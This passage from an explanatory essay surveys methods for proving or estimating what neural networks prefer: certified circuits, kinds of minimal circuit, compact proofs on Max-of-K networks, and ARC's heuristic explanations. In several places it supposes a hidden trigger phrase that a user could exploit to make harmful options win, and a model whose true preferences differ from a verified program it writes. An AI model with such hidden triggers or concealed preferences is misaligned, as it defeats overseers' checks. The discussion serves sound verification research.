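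The researchers compared circuits certified for the patching guarantee with ones found by setting the other components to zero or to their average values. The guarantee held for 33 to 63% of the latter, depending on the task and the method. These percentages leave out cases where the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the total for the colour photographs. The certified circuits for those photographs took 90 minutes each and kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so they hardly simplified the network.

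In the classification tasks, the guarantee compares only the output for the correct class, so another class's output could rise enough to change the circuit's answer without violating the guarantee. On the digits, the researchers also tried requiring every output to stay within 4 of the full network's. Only 6% of sampled circuits met this requirement, and certified circuits needed 28.1 of the 34 neurons on average. For a claim about choices, the natural quantity to compare is the difference between two options' totals, since this determines which one the model chooses.

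Larger boxes also require larger circuits. When the boxes for the digits extended 0.05 each way instead of 0.01, certified circuits grew to 28.8 neurons and no sampled circuit held. The sampled circuits mostly failed because they left out neurons. At this size, they lacked on average 16.1 of the neurons in the certified circuits and included only 0.1 that the certified circuits did not.

### The region a claim about preferences needs

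The boxes in these experiments contain slightly altered versions of known images. Proving a claim about preferences requires a region that includes every input on which something outside the circuit could change the model's choice. Nobody has a list of these inputs, because researchers would already have tested any they had thought of.

It is therefore safer to start from every input the system could receive in use than from the test inputs. In the toy model, this means letting t range from 0 to 1, along with help and harm. It also means letting t differ between the two options, because a bonus that both receive doesn't affect the choice. For a language model, the region of inputs would have to include the surrounding prompt and any user request to play an evil character.

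Restricting the system can sometimes make the region smaller. If a filter rejects every option with t above 0.1, the error is at most 0.3, which is below 0.4, so the low-harm option still wins. The theorem then covers the network and the filter together, and someone has to show that the filter works.

A failed proof can also be useful. If the verifier reports a counterexample with t = 1, the researcher learns that the path from t matters and can add it to the circuit. The new circuit matches the network on every input, but its output is u + 3t, and low-harm options do not always win under that output.

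### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The full network always agrees with itself, so the guarantees are informative only if the circuit is reasonably small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" using XOR, which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

Their example has two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The network XORs all six. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful if XORing its components gives x₂ for every input.

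- A faithful circuit is quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it. All six components together meet this condition, because removing v₁ breaks the circuit, although removing v₆ does not.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. This is true of v₁, v₂ and v₃ together, but removing v₂ and v₃ at the same time leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself.
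- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of components breaks it. The pair v₂ and v₄ is an example, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂ and neither component is enough alone.
- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer components. Here that circuit is v₁.

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅, but removing any one of these breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal.

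A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with very few checks. Finding a locally minimal circuit may take several passes through the components. A single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The test in the XOR example isn't monotonic, because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

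Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it requires both guarantees at once and two other conditions hold. The patching region must contain the input region, and any combination of component values taken from different inputs must be one that a single input can produce. The toy model doesn't meet the second condition. An option with help 1 and harm 0 gives h1 = 1, and one with help 0.5 and harm 0 gives h2 = 0.5, but no option gives both.

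For monotonic tests, finding groups of components whose removal breaks the full network also gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each group, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that meets this condition. On the digits, some circuits from the single-pass method were as small as this bound. But even with groups of at most three neurons, each image required thousands of queries to the verifier.

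In one run, the smallest circuit was empty, and the researchers excluded it from their results. The smallest circuit would also be empty in the original toy model with a tolerance of 2, because u lies between −2 and 0, so a circuit with no components that always outputs 0 would pass. The tolerance therefore must be small compared with the differences in score that the claim is about.

### How far the method is from language models

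The largest of these networks had 72 components to consider. GPT-2's smallest version has about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and other parts. If the verifier needed 45 seconds to check each connection, the usual limit in the image experiments, a single pass would take 17 days. A binary search would need only about 15 checks, but it could return a circuit with many unnecessary parts.

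Nobody has shown that a verifier could settle even one such query for the whole of GPT-2, which is a bigger problem than speed. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. The siamese encoding makes the task harder by adding a second copy of the model.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, did apply their method to GPT-2, but they certify something different. They search for a circuit many times, each time using a set of examples of the behaviour with some deleted at random, and keep the components that nearly every search selects. They can then guarantee, with a stated level of confidence, that most searches would still select each of these components if a few of the examples were changed. On language tasks, their circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than uncertified ones, with the same or better accuracy.

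This kind of certificate shows that the circuit is stable, but not that it agrees with the model. Suppose every search deletes each example with probability 0.9 and a decision needs 95% of the votes. By the certificate's formula, it covers up to five changes. If all the original examples have t = 0, every search leaves out the path from t. If someone adds five examples with t = 1, about 59% of searches see none of them, so the majority still leaves out that path.

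### Several circuits for one behaviour

In the XOR example, v₁ is a faithful circuit, and so is the pair v₂ and v₄. The two circuits share no components and suggest different accounts of how the network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR and listed its possible circuits. Of these, 85 reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. As they increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four tasks.

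Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report a similar result for GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. They found one circuit with 1,158 connections, then searched for another while penalising overlap with the first. The second circuit had 1,289 connections, only 96 of which were in the first. Each circuit produced the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

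These circuits may not show what GPT-2 normally relies on. When the researchers removed the first circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. So although the second circuit works with the rest of the network off, keeping most of it was not enough with the rest on. The same thing happens in the XOR example, where removing v₁ leaves v₂ and v₄, which are faithful by themselves, but the five remaining components always XOR to 0.

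The patching guarantee is stricter because the rest of the network stays active, but more than one circuit can still pass it. In the XOR example, v₁ alone passes for all inputs, and so does the pair v₂ and v₄. For either circuit, the components outside it XOR to 0 as long as their values all come from the same input. If each component could take its values independently, both circuits would fail, and the smallest circuit to pass would contain v₁ to v₅.

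There is less evidence for larger models. Yavuz patched 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to change their answers to two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. For some of the questions where this worked, patching either of two non-overlapping groups of those neurons was enough to make the model favour the wrong answer. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

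One reply is that circuits can look different and still perform the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work that found this, but reports that its own alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits are still meaningful, but each is only one of many valid accounts of how the model performs the task.

A theorem about what the network chooses doesn't require the circuit to be unique. If two circuits each agree with the full network to within δ throughout a region, their outputs differ by at most 2δ there, and a proof that uses either one establishes what the network chooses in that region. Uniqueness matters if the claim is about why the network chooses as it does, or is meant to cover inputs outside the region. For example, circuits that compute u and u + 3t give identical scores when t = 0 but differ by 3 when t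 = 1.

Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve this, since the circuit for u is the smaller of the two and leaves out t. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity is enough, and ask why one extra component should rule out a completely different explanation. They suggest a stricter standard from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for every component of the network or give a causal reason for leaving it out. A researcher who proposed u as the toy model's utility would then have to explain why the path from t can be ignored, even if t had been 0 in every test.

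## Reducing the cost of proof by understanding the weights

A verifier that knows only a network's architecture may have to consider a huge number of cases. Someone who knows how the weights produce the output can often skip most of them. In the toy model, let help and harm take only whole hundredths. The claim that low-harm options outscore high-harm ones then covers 561 options with harm at most 0.1 and 2,601 with harm at least 0.5, so testing all of them takes 3,162 runs. But the network's formula simplifies to

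u = −b − min(a, b)

and this never rises when help or harm increases. The lowest low-harm score is therefore at help 1 and harm 0.1, and the highest high-harm score is at help 0.5 and harm 0.5. Two runs give −0.2 and −1, which proves the claim.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a program that computes a number from a network's weights. The second is an argument on paper that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound on its accuracy. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and don't count the time people spend finding the argument.

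A different score, such as the share of pairs in which a model picks the less harmful option, could replace accuracy. That score would suit a specification like "at least 95% of the pairs in this list". The programs divide the inputs into cases and count a case only if they can show that the network is right on every input in it, so a bound of 95% also comes with a set of inputs on which the network makes no mistakes.

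### A network that picks the largest number

The task, Max-of-K, is to read K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The main experiments used K = 4, which gives about 17 million possible sequences. Each network was a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no ReLU neurons. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

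The numbers reach the network as 64 unrelated symbols, so it has to learn their order. Gross and colleagues found that the networks arrange them by size along a single direction. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the head then copies whatever it attends to. In the sequence 38, 40, 38, 38, the 40 gets about 80% of the attention, but if the other three numbers are 39s, it gets about 53%. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

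The network resembles a model that picks the option with the highest utility, since it has learned to rank items along one direction and has a mechanism that selects the top item. But it is an easier case, because the task fixes the correct order and nobody has to work out what the symbols stand for.

### What each insight saves

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy, at a cost of about 2⁴⁷ operations.

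The next proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the sequence 10, 40, 25, 7, a mixture of 10 and 25 can't draw more attention away from the 40 than the worse of the two would by itself. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the worst possible order instead of trying each one. The researchers call this proof cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of symbols. It needs about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Gross told Filan (2025) in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that this step requires knowing only that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. The proof treats everything else as error.

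Sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Since larger numbers get more attention, the program can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about the group. It must then count a sequence as wrong if any other number is too close to the largest. If it required a gap of at least 5 in every case, it would count 23% of sequences as wrong before examining the network. The program instead uses different gaps for different cases.

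The bound also loosens when the program separately minimizes quantities that depend on the same number and adds the results, because each minimum may use a different value of that number. Interval bounds on the toy model had the same problem with the value of help. The researchers fix this by moving the average of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums, so that the parts that cancel do so first. This doubled the bound of the basic sub-cubic proof.

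| Proof | Operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to a few main directions | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on what those directions leave out | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The 102 strategies were brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. The proofs in the last two rows of the table use the most detailed understanding of attention, but on networks this small they need no less computation than the basic sub-cubic proof. They wouldn't save much on larger networks either, because the researchers found no way to check the copying step with less computation, and that step accounts for most of the total as the number of symbols grows.

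Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding of the network were shorter but gave weaker bounds. The quality of the understanding also mattered. Among proofs that reduced attention to a single direction, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention was close to one direction. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between networks. A researcher can therefore grade an explanation of a network by its proof length and bound together. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses using compact proofs in this way to assess both accuracy and simplicity.

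The savings in computation are much larger for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and certified accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for the three lengths. The researchers could only estimate the true accuracies by sampling, which gave values between 99.5% and 99.9%.

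### How small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The main component of the product is about 620 times larger than the next. Most of the remainder looks like random noise, and the network doesn't appear to depend on it, but a proof still has to show that it doesn't harm the network's performance.

In one network, after the researchers had separated out the leading components, the noise changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the noise hardly matters. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which the shortest proofs try to avoid. The researchers compared several cheaper bounds:

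| Method | Bound on the noise |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and compare the entries | 1.85 |
| Multiply the matrices, then find the most the result can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply those figures | 43 |
| Use only the sum of the squared entries in each matrix | 2,732 |

With a bound of 43, the proof can't rule out that noise outweighs a difference of six between two numbers. A bound of 2,732 exceeds the whole difference in score between 0 and 63, about 440. The researchers also devised a better method, which gave a bound of 5.7 without multiplying all four matrices together. A version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights gave 97.

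These bounds are loose because they assume that each matrix stretches exactly the direction in which the previous one left the largest error. Real noise rarely lines up like this, but proving a tighter bound requires a reason why it can't. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason a person could understand.

The problem would be worse for a language model. The probe for Gemma's preferences adds up 5,376 terms. Suppose an explanation predicted each term to within 0.001. If the errors had random signs, they would typically add up to about 0.07. In the worst case they would add up to 5.4, which is more than the average gap of 4.52 between harmless and harmful tasks. An explanation could therefore be very accurate in practice and still fail to prove which task scores higher. In a deep network, errors also pass through many layers before they reach this sum.

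### Beyond Max-of-K

Gross and co-authors have since applied the method to networks that do modular addition (as on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2) and to networks that compute other group operations. Gross explained to Filan that the ReLU neurons in the modular addition networks approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron covering one strip. Proving facts about an idealised version of such a network takes little compute. Nearly all the work is in bounding the gap between that version and the real network, which takes as much compute as running the network several times. The techniques for bounding errors in Max-of-K also worked on both new tasks, and the ReLU neurons were the hardest part to simplify.

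The next project studied language models using a crosscoder, a second network that learns to reproduce a model's activations at all layers from a limited number of active features. The plan was to bound what each feature does as it passes through the model, and then how much each pair of features interacts. This would replace a calculation for every input with one for every pair of features. Four weeks in, Gross expected the accuracy bounds to be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as inputs. He also hadn't worked out whether the method would take less computation than brute force. He thought it would still be useful to learn which interactions contributed most to the error, since these would be the parts of the model that the features didn't explain.

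Gross did not expect proofs about deployed models as they stand, but he saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to change the models. For example, developers could train a model further to suppress its noise, or rearrange its internal directions so that the overlap between them is easy to bound. This would produce a different network, so its preferences would have to be measured again.

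### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the Max-of-K work but concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, argues that proof is too strict a standard because it must account for every way the parts of a network could interact. Proving that something has no hidden structure is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately.

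ARC proposes "heuristic explanations", which give a best guess by treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. The guess changes when someone finds more structure. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote one for Max-of-K that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the certified bounds are, but unlike a correct lower bound, they can be too high.

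In a heuristic explanation of the Gemma example, we would assume that the 5,376 errors have unrelated signs, which gives an expected total error of about 0.07. This estimate could be enough to predict which task scores higher. The prediction would be wrong if the errors shared a sign for some reason nobody had noticed.

### Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation has no proof length, so ARC measures its quality by total surprise, where lower is better. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit. The total is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning how many coincidences it relies on, plus the surprise that remains in the behaviour once we have the explanation.

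The worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. These feed a top half made of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. The same inputs feed a bottom half of the same shape, and a final gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
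|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. This barely lowers the total, but the last step builds on it. Once we also match the AND and OR gates, the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE and the output is too.

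Of these three explanations, only the last is a proof. By this measure, listing a circuit's outputs is sometimes better than finding a pattern. If we count in the same way for a circuit with n inputs, where n is a power of two, the full explanation takes 3n − 1 bits and the list takes 2ⁿ. With two inputs, the explanation takes 5 bits and the list takes 4. With 16 inputs, the explanation takes 47 bits and the list takes 65,536. ARC accepts that a lookup table may be the best explanation when a network has memorised facts, and the same could be true of some of a model's preferences.

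### What an estimate can miss

We earlier considered a version of the toy model that chooses by u + 3t, where t is 1 if an option's description contains a certain phrase. If t is 0 on every input we are trying to explain, surprise accounting gives us no reason to use bits to describe the path from t. The explanation that uses the fewest bits is then that the network chooses by u, which is the same mistake as picking the smallest circuit.

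Knowing about t may not be enough. Suppose the phrase appears in one in a million descriptions, regardless of how harmful the option is. A heuristic explanation would correctly estimate that a high-harm option beats a low-harm one about once in a million choices. But if a user learns the phrase and adds it only to harmful options, those options win every time. The estimate relied on the phrase being unrelated to harm, whereas a proof for every value of t would not.

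ARC hopes to reduce this risk by searching thoroughly for structure. It suggests starting with a general explanation that has adjustable parameters, then tuning them to minimise total surprise while the model trains. That should help the explanation account for how training shaped the model, including any hidden triggers. In 2024, ARC was still designing algorithms to do this.

According to *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, the programme now has the more specific goal of finding methods whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling. This would be most valuable for rare events. If a model makes a terrible choice once in ten million times, a million test runs will probably miss it, but an estimate that uses the weights might not. However, the certificate would only cover the estimate's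 accuracy for a stated distribution of inputs, so it wouldn't rule out the terrible choice on every input.

Language models also raise a difficulty that circuits and Max-of-K don't, because nobody has an exact mathematical description of the text people write, as there is for random sequences of numbers. A language model's behavior depends partly on which facts and phrases tend to occur together in that text, so an explanation would have to include these regularities as well as the structure of the weights.

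A compromise is to prove what we can and sample the rest. Filan suggested computing a random selection of entries in the product of the attention matrices, and Gross liked the idea but hadn't worked out the details. The product has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. If we check 300 and find them all small, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are large. But if only one entry is large, we will miss it 93% of the time.

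### Whether AI can write the proofs

Formal proofs are expensive to write. Gross told Filan that verifying software has typically taken 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code. Linux has about 30 million lines of code, so its proof might need 300 million to 3 billion lines. In early 2025, he thought AI models could already write routine proofs, especially when they received error messages from the proof checker. He thought most of the remaining work was engineering. People could then pay for computation instead of expert labour, and the checker would catch the AI's mistakes.

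He also listed several obstacles. Models had seen fewer formal proofs than ordinary programs in training. A small error invalidates a proof but may leave a program useful. Proof checkers can also be extremely slow on large problems. During his doctorate, Gross estimated that one check would take more than 4 million years, and he blamed such delays almost entirely on the checkers.

The verifier that Claude Opus 4.8 mostly wrote for the 2026 competition somewhat supports his optimism. It is good evidence that AI can build verification software, but weaker evidence about the cost of proof, because it finished behind the best existing verifier.

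Making a proof easier to write doesn't make it shorter to check. The brute-force proof for sequences of 20 numbers takes 2¹⁴⁸ operations whoever writes it. The two-minute proof exists because the networks attend to the largest number and copy it, and a network that had memorised its answers might have no such shortcut. But an AI could find structure that people have missed, and Gross sees this as a good use for compact proofs. We can check whether a proof is short and its bound is tight, whereas we can't easily tell whether an AI has labelled neurons correctly. A short proof with a tight bound would establish that a good explanation exists, even if people needed help to understand it. If the AI didn't find one, we wouldn't know whether there was no such explanation or the search was poor.

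Someone also has to choose which statement to prove. Gross thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, because even a modest statement can have large consequences. His example is a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". Such a proof would also rule out attacks that let an outsider run arbitrary code, since that code could print a document. He suggests starting with a weak stand-in for safety, such as "another model judges the output to be safe". A short enough proof would reveal how the model produces outputs that look safe, and readers could then see whether those outputs are in fact safe.

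Filan doubted that good performance on a dataset would be much evidence about rare catastrophes, or about outputs that look good but aren't. Gross replied that the proof could cover a much wider set of inputs, and that understanding why outputs look good would help people find the cases where they aren't good. This depends on a proof short enough to learn from. Filan said that the power of such a proof made him more pessimistic about getting one, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

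The browser example also relies on everyone knowing what printing is. The meaning of "harm" is less clear, and neither a better proof writer nor a proof checker would detect the error if the toy model's b measured something other than harm.

For high-stakes uses, Gross would rather prove things about an AI's outputs than about the AI itself. A language model could write a small program that ranks options, along with a proof that the program always puts less harmful options first. This may well be a safer way to build a system, but the proof would only cover the program's ranking, and the model that wrote the program could still have different preferences.
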